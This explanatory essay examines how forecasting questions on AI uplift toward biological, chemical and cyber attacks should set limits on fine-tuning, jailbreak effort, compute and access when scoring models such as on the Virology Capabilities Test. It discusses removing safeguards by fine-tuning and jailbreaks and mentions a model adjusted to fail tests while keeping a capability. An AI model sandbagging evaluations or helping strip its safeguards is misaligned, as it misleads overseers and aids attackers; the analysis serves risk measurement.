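# Elicitation-budget clauses in forecasting questions about AI uplift

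## Uplift questions, capability scores and developer mitigations

Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus publish questions about future events, collect probabilities from their users, and settle each question by rules written in advance. Some of these questions concern AI uplift, the help an AI system gives someone who wants to carry out a biological, chemical or cyber attack. Many of them depend on a test score. A basic version reads: "Will any AI model score at least X on a virology troubleshooting test by date D?" An elicitation-budget clause specifies how much effort the tester may put into getting the model to score well. Without one, two careful testers can reach opposite answers about the same model.

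Suppose X is 50%. Two testers can both follow the forecasting question as written and reach different answers. The first tests the public chatbot and marks declined questions as wrong. The model would get 54% of the test questions right if it answered them all, but the chatbot declines a third of them. If the declined questions are as hard as the others, the score is 36% and the forecasting question resolves NO. The second tester uses a version from which the developer has removed the safeguards. It answers every test question and scores 54%, so the forecasting question resolves YES.

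The refusal rate in that example is invented, but SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes a similar real case. Before the limited release of OpenAI's model in June 2026, SecureBio, an independent evaluator of biological risk from AI, tested the launch candidate and a "railfree" variant without the filters around the model or the trained habit of refusing. One task tested whether a model could get past the screening that DNA-synthesis companies apply to orders. The launch candidate refused the task outright, while the railfree variant scored higher than any other model SecureBio had tested, though by a known method that would be inconvenient in practice.

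The gap does not appear on every test. When SecureBio ran a pre-release checkpoint of the earlier GPT-5.5 on its main virology test in April 2026, it saw no refusals. But OpenAI had switched off its biological content filters for that run, so the result is little evidence of how the public product would have behaved. On a related test about especially dangerous human pathogens, Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions and GPT-5.4 refused 35%. To account for refusals, SecureBio uses "refusal-corrected" scores, which count only the questions a model answered. This correction is reasonable at a 35% refusal rate, but above 90% the score rests on fewer than one question in ten, and the model's refusals determine which ones.

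### Terms, and the parts of a budget

An uplift question is a forecasting question on whether AI raises an attacker's ability to cause biological, chemical or cyber harm. Its resolution criteria are the written rules for resolving it as YES, NO or a number, or for annulling it. Some criteria use a proxy, which is a measurable stand-in for the attack capability, such as a benchmark score. A default rule determines how the question resolves if nobody publishes a qualifying test, which can easily happen.

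Elicitation is work done on a trained model to bring out its full performance on a task. The elicitation budget is the set of limits within which a score counts. It has seven parts:

- Fine-tuning: whether the tester may train the finished model further, by what method and for how many steps.
- Compute: how much processing the tester may spend, both on that extra training and on the model's reasoning at the time of the test.
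- Data: which examples, and how many, the tester may use to train or prompt the model.
- Jailbreak effort: how many hours, and whose, may go into getting past refusals and filters.
- Scaffolding: what software the tester may put around the model to give it tools, memory, planning steps or several tries.
- Attempts: how many tries each question gets, and whether the best try or the average counts.
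- Access level: whether the tester reaches the model through the public interface, vetted access, a fine-tuning interface, a safeguards-off version or the weights themselves (the numbers, also called parameters, that hold what the model has learnt).

Evaluators already make these choices, usually without a question writer in mind. METR (2026), a group that measures what AI systems can do, tested GPT-5.6 Sol using the final and railfree versions, which OpenAI provided with a setup guide for Codex, its scaffolding for coding work. This determined the access level and part of the scaffolding. Compute varies with the purpose of the test. OpenAI measures safety behaviour at the lowest reasoning settings because most usage happens there, according to its system card for the August release of GPT-5.6. SecureBio ran the virology test at the "xhigh" reasoning setting to find out what GPT-5.5 could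 do. A question that mentions only "the model's score" could refer to a score at either setting.

These choices produce three kinds of score. The deployed score is measured on the model ordinary users get, with all safeguards on. The safeguards-off score is measured on a version without refusals or classifiers, which developers call "helpful-only", "pre-mitigation" or, in OpenAI's case, "railfree". The budgeted score is the best score reachable from a stated starting point within a stated elicitation budget. A related quantity, the crossing cost, is the least elicitation effort that brings a given model up to the question's threshold.

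Published results do not always fit one of these kinds. The GPT-5.6 Sol launch candidate in SecureBio's capability tests had its outside filters disabled but kept its trained refusals, so its results are neither deployed nor safeguards-off scores. Even a helpful-only model may refuse some tasks. In the chemical and biological chapter of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that its helpful-only version still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of biology tasks that were harmful or dual-use (useful for both research and harm). Anthropic judges the effect too small to change its conclusions, but it would matter to a question whose threshold lay a point or two from the measured score.

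### The Virology Capabilities Test

The virology troubleshooting test in the bare question has a real counterpart, SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). It has 322 multiple-choice questions, many with images, on the practical work of a virology laboratory: isolating viruses, modifying them genetically, growing tissue cultures, and working out why an experiment failed. Much of this is tacit knowledge, which laboratory workers pick up from practice and seldom write down. SecureBio aimed the test at methods with dual-use potential and left out general molecular biology and overtly hazardous material.

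The human baseline is low. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) quotes the test's makers as finding that expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions within their own sub-areas. OpenAI's o3 reached 43.8% in 2025, and scores published between April and September 2026 range from 52% to 59%.

| Test-taker | Score | Reported by | Conditions |
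|---|---|---|---|
| Expert virologists | 22.1% | Ho and Berg | Own sub-areas, internet allowed |
| GPT-5.5, pre-release | 52.0% | SecureBio | Outside filters off, trained refusals kept |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 54% | SecureBio | Outside filters off, no Codex scaffolding |
| Claude Opus 5 | 55% | Anthropic | Anthropic's updated version of the test |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 58% | Anthropic | Anthropic's updated version of the test |
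| Claude Mythos 5 | 59% | Anthropic | Anthropic's updated version of the test |

SecureBio found that the GPT-5.5 checkpoint outscored every expert who had taken the test, although experts often answer only a subset of the questions. A new forecasting question with its threshold at the expert average would therefore be settled before it opened. The question writer has to set the threshold X above current scores, where small differences in method begin to matter.

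Anthropic's card, for example, reports VCT scores from before and after the company updated its implementation to support the reasoning settings of newer models. Opus 5 scored 59% on the old implementation and 55% on the new one, while Mythos 5 scored 56% on the old and 59% on the new. Anthropic does not consider these differences meaningful for its risk assessment, and for that purpose it is probably right. But a question about either model with a threshold of 58% would have resolved differently under the two implementations.

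It is less clear than the table suggests which snapshot of the model produced each score. Anthropic writes that refusals tended to lower scores on its automated tests on known biological weapons, including the VCT, and that several of the scores therefore come from an earlier helpful-only snapshot. Elsewhere in the same chapter, it writes that the evaluations ran on the final snapshot of Mythos 5.1. Anyone resolving a question that requires a safeguards-off score would have to ask Anthropic which snapshot was used. SecureBio now has a public dashboard of its scores, including the VCT, which it computes under identical configurations for all models. Naming this dashboard as the source in a forecasting question partly solves the problem by removing differences between companies' setups.

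Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes AI-assisted biological attacks as low-probability, high-impact events. A question that resolves YES only after such an attack will most likely stay at NO for years, however model capabilities change, and a YES would come too late to be useful. Benchmark scores are a more practical proxy because they arrive with most major model releases. Ho and Berg add that benchmarks are the only type of evaluation that allows easy numerical comparison over time and across companies. They also rate the VCT well above its main rivals as a guide to biological risk, because its questions target practical knowledge relevant to creating pathogens. They found that questions in one rival, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), were often closer to a science quiz.

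Ho and Berg argue that a poor score on a proxy is a good sign that a model adds little risk. A high score is ambiguous, because written questions leave out hands-on skill and access to a laboratory. Trials in which people attempt the work with and without AI address part of this gap but cost much more. If an uplift question resolves YES based on the VCT, that is far better evidence that the model knows enough to help than that attacks are now more likely. The likelihood of attacks also depends on which version of the model an attacker can access, and therefore on how the developer has restricted it.

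### Where mitigations act

A mitigation is anything a developer does to keep a model from giving dangerous help. Question writers can usefully sort mitigations by where they act, because that determines whether the capability is still in the weights for a tester to find.

| Mitigation | Where it acts | Does the capability remain in the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | On the model's habits of response | Yes; the model has learnt to decline |
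| Input and output classifiers | In separate software that reads prompts and answers and blocks some of them | Yes, untouched |
| Account vetting | On who may use which version | Yes, untouched |
| Withheld weights | On who holds the file of parameters | Yes, untouched |
| Data filtering | On the training data, before the model learns from it | Meant not to; some may be learnt anyway |
| Unlearning | On the parameters, after the model has learnt | Meant not to; the method may hide knowledge instead of erasing it |

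Refusal training and classifiers are behavioural mitigations, which block or refuse answers without removing the capability from the model. Refusal training does change the weights, but it affects how readily the model answers and leaves its knowledge of virology intact. Developers usually combine several mitigations. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) describes demonstrations of correct refusal during training, a fixed text placed before every API conversation to remind the model of the safety policy, and input filters against abuse. The fixed text and the filters do not change the weights.

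A model can also refuse a task and still help with it. On one planning task in SecureBio's tests of GPT-5.5, every run contained a statement of refusal, but the model still earned points because it then offered an "alternative" that met many of the criteria for the original task. Testers who score every refusal as zero will record less help than the model gave, so the question writer has to specify in the resolution criteria whether to do that or grade the whole answer.

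Account vetting and withheld weights control access to a model without changing what it knows or how it is disposed to answer. Vetting can therefore create a large gap between the public product and the underlying capability. For example, Anthropic's September model has two names, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, with identical weights. Fable is open to everyone and has additional safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, some of which Mythos relaxes for vetted people and organisations. Questions about "Fable 5.1" and "Mythos 5.1" could therefore resolve in opposite directions, and a question about "any AI model" leaves unclear whether a version open only to vetted users counts.

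Withholding a model's weights restricts both attackers and outside testers. While the developer keeps the weights on its own servers, an attacker has to get through the safeguards or steal the file, and Anthropic lists security against such theft among its protections. Nobody outside the company can remove the refusals by fine-tuning unless the company offers an interface for it, so a safeguards-off score exists only if the developer produces one or gives testers access to a version that allows one. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone with the hardware can fine-tune them and use the model without the classifiers that ran on the developer's servers.

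Data filtering and unlearning are weight-level mitigations, meant to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model's parameters. Both require a decision about which knowledge is dangerous enough to remove. SecureBio built BioTIER to inform both data exclusion and refusal policies. It contains 542 prompts, which experts sorted into those a model should refuse and those it should answer. WMDP, a benchmark that Ho and Berg rate below the VCT, may resemble a quiz because its makers had a similar purpose, which was to help develop unlearning methods.

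The two kinds of mitigation affect scores differently. A new classifier can quickly lower the deployed score without changing the safeguards-off score. Successful data filtering lowers both, and a tester who wants to recover the old score has to restore the missing knowledge through fine-tuning or documents supplied during the test. The question writer decides whether that counts as revealing what the model can do or teaching it something new by setting the allowances for fine-tuning, data and scaffolding.

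## How a budget decides whether a mitigation can settle a question

A developer's mitigations lower some scores but not others, so they can change the answer to an uplift question only if the resolution criteria count a score they lower. Let S(m, a, b) be the best score that any procedure within elicitation budget b can reach on model m at access level a. Access level is one of the seven parts of a budget, but it has its own variable because the developer controls it, while testers choose how much of the other six to use.

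The deployed, safeguards-off and budgeted scores are all values of S, or attempts to measure one, at different settings of a and b.

### The best score within a budget

Raising a limit in b never lowers S, because the tester can still use any procedure that the smaller budget allowed. This holds even though extra effort sometimes makes a model worse. If a model improves after one hour of fine-tuning but ten would damage it, a tester with a ten-hour limit can stop after one.

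S has to mean the best procedure's average score over repeated runs, because a single run can score high by luck. On a test with 322 questions, the length of the VCT, chance alone can give a score near 45% a standard deviation of up to 2.8 percentage points. A procedure that averages 42% could then reach 45% in as many as one run in seven. At that rate, a tester who ran it ten times and reported the highest result would reach 45% about 80% of the time. A question writer who prefers to count the best single run has to cap the number of runs.

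A budget is a list of limits, and one budget is larger than another only if none of its limits is smaller. Many pairs of budgets therefore can't be ranked. For example, one budget might allow 100 hours of jailbreak effort and no fine-tuning, while another allows 50 hours of fine-tuning on one chip and no jailbreak effort. Either could produce the higher score, depending on the model. Converting every limit into money helps a little, but no amount of spending provides a fine-tuning interface that the developer has chosen not to offer, and spending can make up for a lack of time only up to a point.

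A single figure for "attacker effort" has the same problem, because it would hide differences that affect how to test a model. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, rates attackers on six attributes: technical sophistication, prior domain knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. One of his examples is a radicalised graduate researcher in microbiology who works alone for months with less than $1,000 and little skill with AI. Another is a criminal group of five with $50,000 to $1 million, some fluency with AI and a horizon of one to seven days. Zhang considers the two broadly similar in overall capability, but he would test a model differently for each because the researcher needs help with planning and the group needs knowledge about its target.

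Any score that a tester obtains within the budget is a lower bound on S, because a better procedure may exist. The gap can be large. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, cite a case in which researchers used tools, step-by-step reasoning and other techniques to improve results on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to 20 times. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* presents careful elicitation as a way to avoid underestimating models. If a company publishes a score of 40% and the threshold is 45%, forecasters know only that the company's testers did not reach the threshold.

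### Crossing cost

If only one limit matters, such as hours of fine-tuning, C is the smallest number of hours that brings S up to the threshold. S never falls as the budget grows, so it also reaches the threshold at every larger budget. If the resolver knew S exactly, the question would resolve YES when C ≤ b and NO when C > b.

Now let C₀ be the crossing cost before a mitigation and C₁ the crossing cost after it. The mitigation turns YES into NO only if

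C₀ ≤ b < C₁.

If the budget is smaller than C₀, the answer was already NO without the mitigation. If the budget is at least C₁, the answer remains YES, though attackers now have to work harder. The condition does not depend on the size of the improvement. A mitigation that multiplies the crossing cost by 100 can leave the answer unchanged, while one that adds 5% can change it to NO if the budget falls within that 5% increase.

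With most models, testers have several possible routes to the threshold, including fine-tuning, jailbreaks, better scaffolding and documents supplied in the prompt. The mitigation has to close every route that the budget allows. A new classifier might increase the time needed to jailbreak the model from two hours to 500, but it will not change the answer if the clause also allows testers to use a version without classifiers. Closing each route separately may not be enough, since a little fine-tuning and a few hours of jailbreaking could succeed together where neither would alone. Strictly, the score has to stay below the threshold when a tester uses all the allowances at once.

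Shah and colleagues describe a gold standard for suppressing a capability, under which restoring it would take about as many resources as creating it in a model that never had it. A mitigation can't do better than that. They add that researchers dispute whether any current unlearning method truly removes knowledge from the weights. The standard also tells question writers when a budget is too large. With more than that amount, a tester could teach the subject to a model that had never learnt it, so the answer would be YES whatever the developer had done.

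### An invented example

In a made-up example, a question has a threshold of 45%, and the model scores 52% with its safeguards off and 8% as deployed. The developer lets customers fine-tune the deployed model through an interface. One GPU-hour of fine-tuning (an hour's work on one of the chips used to train AI models) raises the score to 30%, and ten GPU-hours raise it to 47%.

| What the clause counts | Score | Resolution | Did the safeguards change the answer? |
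|---|---|---|---|
| The deployed score | 8% | NO | Yes |
| The deployed model plus up to 1 GPU-hour of fine-tuning | 30% | NO, as far as anyone knows | Yes, as far as anyone knows |
| The deployed model plus up to 10 GPU-hours of fine-tuning | 47% | YES | No |
| The safeguards-off score | 52% | YES | No; this version has none |

Without safeguards, the model passes the threshold with no fine-tuning, so C₀ is zero. With them, C₁ was between one and ten GPU-hours in the tests. The safeguards therefore decide the answer for budgets of zero and one GPU-hour, which fall between C₀ and C₁, but not for ten GPU-hours, which is above C₁. A question with a limit of five GPU-hours would have no clear answer, because nobody has tested that budget. Someone with a better method might also reach 45% in less than one GPU-hour.

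Suppose the developer now retrains the model to remove much of its virology knowledge. The safeguards-off score falls to 33%, and fine-tuning raises it to only 38% after ten GPU-hours and 46% after 40. The clause with the ten-hour limit now resolves NO, which seems fair because the model has become harder to misuse. The safeguards-off clause also resolves NO. Yet anyone who can fine-tune the model can still reach the threshold in less than two days on a single chip. The safeguards-off score measures the unprotected model as it is, without the capability that further training can restore, so it can understate the worst case even though it is often treated as the worst case.

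### Proving a YES and failing to prove it

A single run can prove a YES if the tester keeps to the budget and the score clears the threshold by more than luck would explain. S is then above the threshold, even if other testers later fail to reach it. The resolver still has to check that the test questions had not leaked into the model's training data. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for evaluating dangerous capabilities, requires records of where the questions came from and reporting on such leaks before a score is read as capability.

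A NO is a claim about every procedure within the budget, including procedures nobody has thought of yet. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show an AI system is dangerous but cannot show that it is safe. Zhang also reports that Anthropic wrote of Claude Opus 4.6 in the same month that clearly ruling out the next capability threshold might soon be difficult or impossible. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) makes the same judgement about current tests in general. One of its examples is a system that gave bomb-making instructions when users put the request in an unusual form, a weakness researchers discovered only after the system's release.

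Failed attempts are still evidence, and a forecaster can roughly estimate how strong it is. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that the crossing cost is within the budget, and that a team using the whole budget would find a working route half the time if there was one. If a team uses the whole budget and fails, the probability should fall to 43%, then to 27% after a second independent failure and 16% after a third. So one company's failure is weak support for a NO, while failures by several teams after real effort are fairly strong support.

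Independence matters in that calculation because teams that read the same papers will miss the same routes. Shah and colleagues recommend separating the people who attack the safeguards from those who build them, to reduce shared blind spots. The advice applies equally to evidence for a forecasting question, so a developer's own failure to break its safeguards should move the forecast less than an outsider's failure.

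In practice, a question has to resolve on whether somebody showed a qualifying score by the closing date, rather than on S itself. A NO may mean only that the right people did not try. Shah and colleagues warn of a related problem for developers, who may release a widely used model and then learn from a new technique that its safeguards were insufficient. If such a technique appeared a week after the question closed, the NO would be wrong about the model but still correct under the rules.

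### Splitting the forecast into three factors

A forecaster can make this explicit by multiplying three probabilities. One is the probability that a model in scope has the capability, so that enough elicitation would bring it to the threshold. Next comes the probability, if it does, that the crossing cost is within the budget. The last is the probability, if both of those hold, that somebody runs a qualifying test and publishes it in time. With invented values:

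0.8 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.144.

The forecast is about 14%, but the forecaster puts the probability that the capability is present and within reach at 0.8 × 0.6, or 48%. The second figure is more relevant to a reader who wants to know whether attackers could get this help from AI. The forecast is lower because the forecaster doubts that the test will be run and published, and puts the probability of publication at 0.3. If that probability rose to 0.9, perhaps because a government institute promised to run the test, the forecast would triple to 43% without any change in the models.

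Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, uses the same kind of multiplication for a different purpose. To estimate expected deaths from epidemics started by lone attackers, he multiplies six quantities, from the number of people who might have the means to the deaths an epidemic would cause. His central estimate is that the annual probability of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to about 1.0% if AI systems could coach people through both laboratory work and operational planning. He gives these estimates before mitigations so that readers can consider safeguards separately. His six factors all describe attackers or the consequences of an attack, whereas the publication factor describes evaluators and is included only because a forecasting question needs a public source.

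That factor is probably small. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a set of voluntary commitments for developers of the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, commits signatories to giving their full reports to the EU's AI Office. They publish only a summary, and only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. They can remove material that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. A precise account of how little effort it took to bring out a dangerous capability is an obvious candidate for removal.

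Publication may also depend on the result, which makes the default rule important. If a question resolves NO when nobody publishes, the chance that nobody publishes lowers the forecast, as in the calculation above. If the platform annuls the question instead, the forecast covers only the cases in which somebody publishes. It then returns to 48% if testers publish good and bad news at equal rates. But annulment does not correct for selective publication. If testers publish 30% of the results that cross the threshold and 60% of those that do not, only 32% of the questions that resolve will resolve YES.

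### Which score should count

People who agree on all of this can still disagree about which score a question should use. Some would count the deployed score because it is closest to the present risk. Most would-be attackers use the product through a web browser and an account, with its filters on. Safeguards are also part of how developers are supposed to address the danger, so it would be odd to resolve a question about AI uplift as though they did not exist. Anyone with an account can also run the test, which makes it more likely that someone will publish a result.

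A deployed score assumes an attacker who gives up at the first refusal. If a developer's own testers cannot cause harm with a model in a test, Shah and colleagues consider it naive to conclude that outsiders cannot either, unless the developer allows for the greater effort that a bad actor may put in. The deployed score is also easy to push to zero. As they point out in another context, a model can become perfectly harmless by refusing everything. No developer would sell such a model, but one that refused a single virology test would be much easier to sell. Because one change to a filter can move the score, forecasters may end up predicting product decisions.

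Others would count the safeguards-off score, which is closer to what theft or an open release would expose. Shah and colleagues recommend testing models without mitigations that suppress their capabilities, to put an upper bound on the risk. The score is also fairly stable from month to month, and testers do not have to argue about whether they tried hard enough to get past refusals. The EU's code supports part of this view, since signatories agree to give their evaluation teams the model version with the fewest safety mitigations.

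But if a model's weights never leave the developer's servers, this score describes an event that may never happen. It also gives the developer no credit for a classifier, however long it holds out against expert attack. Testers depend on the developer for this score, which also lowers the publication factor. As the invented example showed, the score can be too low as well as too high, because it misses knowledge that an attacker could put back.

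The remaining option is to name an attacker and match the budget to that attacker's means. Shah and colleagues define elicitation similarly. They want a score that reflects what a model could do with enhancement "comparable to what a motivated bad actor would carry out". The EU's code also contains a commitment to match the elicitation capabilities of the relevant misuse actors. Zhang would also have evaluators register the match in advance. For an attacker with basic skills, testers might try only jailbreak prompts, while for an expert they could add fine-tuning, systematic prompt optimisation and scaffolding.

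A matched budget makes a mitigation's effect on the answer depend on how hard the mitigation is to undo, which seems a decisive advantage for most uplift questions. The deployed score fully reflects a filter that an attacker could defeat in an hour, and the safeguards-off score leaves out even one that would hold for a year.

The main objection is that nobody knows where to set the limits, and Shah and colleagues concede this. They write that a model's score can always be improved further, so there is "no clear boundary" for how much elicitation to do. A conservative approach would be to put in more effort than the attacker would, adjusted for quality. They consider that probably too conservative and a poor use of effort, and they leave the right amount as an open question.

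A question writer could use published descriptions of attackers to defend budget limits that differ by a factor of 20 or more. Righetti gives groups of one to five non-experts a budget of $10,000 to $1 million. Zhang, drawing on a study of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, finds that nearly all cost $50,000 or less. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* defines a non-state attacker as roughly ten experienced cybersecurity professionals with several months and up to €1 million, but that definition is meant for protecting model weights from theft. These figures cover a whole operation. Someone planning a biological attack would also have to pay for a laboratory, so the share left for getting answers out of a chatbot could be much smaller.

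Naming the attacker also leaves some choices open, such as whether to count filters on the model's answers. *FUSE* clearly describes its attacker as a person with general scientific literacy but no expertise in the field, who can send repeated queries to a commercial interface and has no laboratory. That fixes the access level and rules out fine-tuning. But *FUSE* measures what the model itself could contribute and treats filtering separately. A question about the same attacker could reasonably count the filters, and it might then resolve the other way.

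Company policies are often less specific. One framework reviewed in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) commits the company to scale its elicitation to the resources of the attackers it has in mind. The framework scored 75% on that criterion and was criticized for not specifying those resources or how much compute went into fine-tuning. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the practices of eight developers with the EU commitment. It lists practices such as flexible limits on how much text a model may process in cyber tests, and reporting results over five attempts in tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Such a list is useful, but someone writing a forecasting question also needs quantities.

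A fixed limit has a deeper problem, because attackers give up at different points. Righetti used past terrorist plots, surveys of forecasters and studies of dieting and gym membership to estimate how long people persist. His rough rule is that half of the remaining attackers drop out each time the required effort doubles, which gives about 32% persisting for three months, 16% for six, 8% for a year and 4% for two years. He stresses that the estimates are uncertain, especially over longer periods. The rule also concerns months spent on a biological weapon, so applying it to elicitation is a guess. But if something like it holds, a mitigation that raises the time needed to cross the threshold from three months to six would deter half of the attackers who would otherwise have succeeded in crossing it. A question with a two-month limit would resolve NO both before and after that change, and one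 with a seven-month limit would resolve YES both times.

The arbitrariness of the budget is a reason to ask about several budgets at once, or to ask for the crossing cost as a number. The other two scores have the same problem, because their limit is also arbitrary. It is set at almost no effort and is implicit in the access level.

### Hardening a model to the limit

If the clause publishes a limit of ten GPU-hours of fine-tuning, a developer who wants a NO has a reason to make the model withstand ten GPU-hours but little reason to make it withstand twenty. The developer could also harden the model against only the fine-tuning method testers are likely to use, leaving other routes open. The question would then resolve NO with C₁ barely above b, and forecasters would be wrong to treat that answer as a sign of general safety.

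A forecasting question on its own probably gives a large company very little reason to retrain a model. The incentive would grow if journalists began to quote the question, or if a regulator or a company's safety framework adopted its limits. If silence counts as NO, a company has an easier way to get a NO than retraining: it can refuse outsiders access and publish nothing. This default could do more damage than a badly chosen number of GPU-hours.

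If the limit is generous and based on a realistic attacker, everybody should want hardening up to that limit, which answers the worry. If the limit is too low, the last bit of hardening achieves little. Under Righetti's halving rule, lengthening an attack from 3 months to 3.3 would deter only about 9% of those who would have lasted three months, yet it could change the answer to a question whose limit lay in between.

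The question writer could also keep the exact limit secret, or publish a range and draw the limit at random after the question closes. Developers would then have to protect the model across the whole range. Forecasters could still make predictions by averaging over the possible limits, but they would have to trust whoever made the draw. Outside testers would have to run the model at several levels of effort, which costs more and makes a qualifying test less likely.

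A simpler change is to limit the resources and leave the method open. If any fine-tuning method within ten GPU-hours counts, a developer cannot pass by blocking one well-known method. The writer can also add a margin. Shah and colleagues describe giving testers who attack a model's safeguards extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the defences or looser filter settings, to make up for the greater effort a real attacker might spend. Some allowance seems reasonable, because a tester usually has weeks and an attacker may have months. It is in slight tension, though, with Shah and colleagues' own doubts about doing more elicitation than the attacker would.

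Developers could also go beyond hardening and adjust a model so that it fails the test while keeping the capability. Shah and colleagues list detecting such changes as one purpose of active elicitation. Testers could find the hidden capability if the clause lets them fine-tune the model, but if only the deployed model's score counts, the failed test would count as a safety success.

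## What existing forecasting questions say about elicitation, and how they resolved

Few forecasting questions about AI set an elicitation budget. Most leave it to whoever runs the test, and some fix one or two parts of it, such as the model version or the number of attempts. The best-documented examples come from the AI 2025 Forecasting Survey, which AI Digest, a publisher of explainers about AI, ran with researchers from the AI Futures Project. Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, 421 people forecast benchmark scores, OpenAI's risk ratings, company revenues and public opinion for the end of 2025. The organisers published the criteria and a progress report in May 2025 in *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025).

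### A score that OpenAI stopped publishing

The survey question closest to uplift was whether OpenAI would report an AI system "as having a pre-mitigation score of High or higher on CBRN" (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks) by 31 December 2025. The score came from the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's process for tracking catastrophic risks and protecting against them (OpenAI, 2023). OpenAI rated its models Low, Medium, High or Critical on CBRN, cybersecurity, persuasion and model autonomy. Under the definition quoted by Epoch AI, a research group that later wrote up the survey with its organisers, a model was High on CBRN if it enabled an expert to develop a novel threat or gave "meaningfully improved assistance that enables anyone with basic training in a relevant field" to create a CBRN threat.

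The word "pre-mitigation" specified one of the seven parts of a budget, the access level. It meant the score with safeguards off, so OpenAI could not turn a YES into a NO by adding refusals or filters. OpenAI's original framework called for fine-tuning models towards the dangerous capability before testing them, but the survey's criteria set no amount of fine-tuning, compute, jailbreak effort or attempts. OpenAI's staff decided those amounts and what rating to give the results.

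Two related questions, on whether OpenAI would report a pre-mitigation score of Medium or higher on cybersecurity and on model autonomy, were easy to resolve. OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card* gave "OpenAI o3-mini (Pre-Mitigation)" a Medium for autonomy, and Deep Research, OpenAI's research agent, then reached Medium on cybersecurity. OpenAI had used the same scale and nearly the same words as the criteria, so nobody had to judge what the models could really do. Both survey questions resolved Yes, as did the copies on Metaculus.

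Sources disagree about the starting levels. Binksmith and colleagues list o1-preview, OpenAI's reasoning model of September 2024, as Low on CBRN and Medium on cybersecurity, while Epoch AI lists it as Medium on CBRN and Low on cybersecurity. The Decoder's *OpenAI classifies o1 AI models as "medium risk" for persuasion and bioweapons* describes OpenAI's scorecard for the o1 family and agrees with Epoch. *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear* also supports Epoch on CBRN, reporting that OpenAI raised its rating from Low for GPT-4o to Medium for o1-preview. Binksmith and colleagues almost certainly swapped the two levels in their report. Their thresholds, High on CBRN and Medium on cybersecurity, make sense only with Epoch's levels, which put each threshold one step above the starting level.

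The error did not affect the resolution, because each criterion stated the level it required. The heading above the four questions was less specific and mentioned only scores that "exceed those reported for o1-preview". Someone who relied on that heading and the mistaken Low would have counted a Medium on CBRN as a YES, although o1-preview was already rated Medium.

In April 2025 OpenAI replaced the framework with a new *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, but no longer persuasion. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that Capabilities Reports, which assess whether a model has crossed a threshold, replaced the old "Preparedness Scorecard". According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the new document does not discuss the details of the capability evaluations, so it leaves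 open how hard OpenAI tries in its tests.

In response, the organisers announced on 8 May that the CBRN and persuasion questions "will resolve AMBIGUOUS", because OpenAI now tracked CBRN differently and no longer tracked persuasion. The decision had little effect at that point, since no model was a candidate for YES. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, the first under the new framework, reported that neither model reached High in any category. However, OpenAI had warned in its earlier card for Deep Research that several biology evaluations put its models "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats.

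A candidate came in July with ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI wrote in its *ChatGPT agent System Card* that it had decided to "treat this launch as High capability in the Biological and Chemical domain" as a precaution. It said it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm, which was its threshold for High. In the *GPT-5* system card, OpenAI treated gpt-5-thinking the same way and used almost identical words.

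After the year ended, Epoch AI recorded the CBRN question as Yes and the persuasion question as not applicable. It explained that forecasters had not expected models to give non-experts meaningful help with CBRN threats, but this "turned out wrong", since GPT-5.2 "seems to have met this bar". Eli Lifland, one of the organisers, was in charge of the resolution decisions, and he says in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* that he kept his own leaderboard entry anonymous for that reason.

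The same question had a third outcome on Metaculus, which still showed it as unresolved in July 2026, although it was scheduled to resolve on 1 January 2026. The forecast for *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st* (2024) was 40% in July 2025, with nine forecasters, and 10% a year later. The persuasion version was also unresolved, at 15%. With so few forecasters, the fall from 40% to 10% is weak evidence of what people thought of OpenAI's July announcement.

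These differences affect forecasters' scores. The median respondent gave the CBRN question a 30% chance of resolving YES. The commonly used Brier score is the squared gap between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. A 30% forecast scores 0.49 if the question resolves YES and 0.09 if it resolves NO. If the organisers annul the question, the forecast is not scored.

### Does "treated as High" count?

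The argument for YES is that a preparedness rating was a decision even under the old framework, recommended by OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group after looking at a range of results. Deciding to treat a model as High looks like the same kind of act. *GPT Agent Is Standing By* quotes Boaz Barak of OpenAI describing ChatGPT agent as "the first model we classified as 'High' capability for biorisk". If the survey question was about how OpenAI would classify its models, that classification supports YES.

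But the criterion required OpenAI to report a system "as having" the score, and OpenAI was careful not to do that. Keren Gu, a safety researcher at the company, repeated the point about definitive evidence in Fortune's *OpenAI ChatGPT agent could aid dangerous bioweapon development* (2025). Taking precautions before the evidence is definitive is not the same as reporting that a system has the score. The scale had also changed. A "pre-mitigation score" on CBRN no longer existed, and the new threshold concerned a novice and severe harm, while the old one referred to people with basic training and had a separate route for experts.

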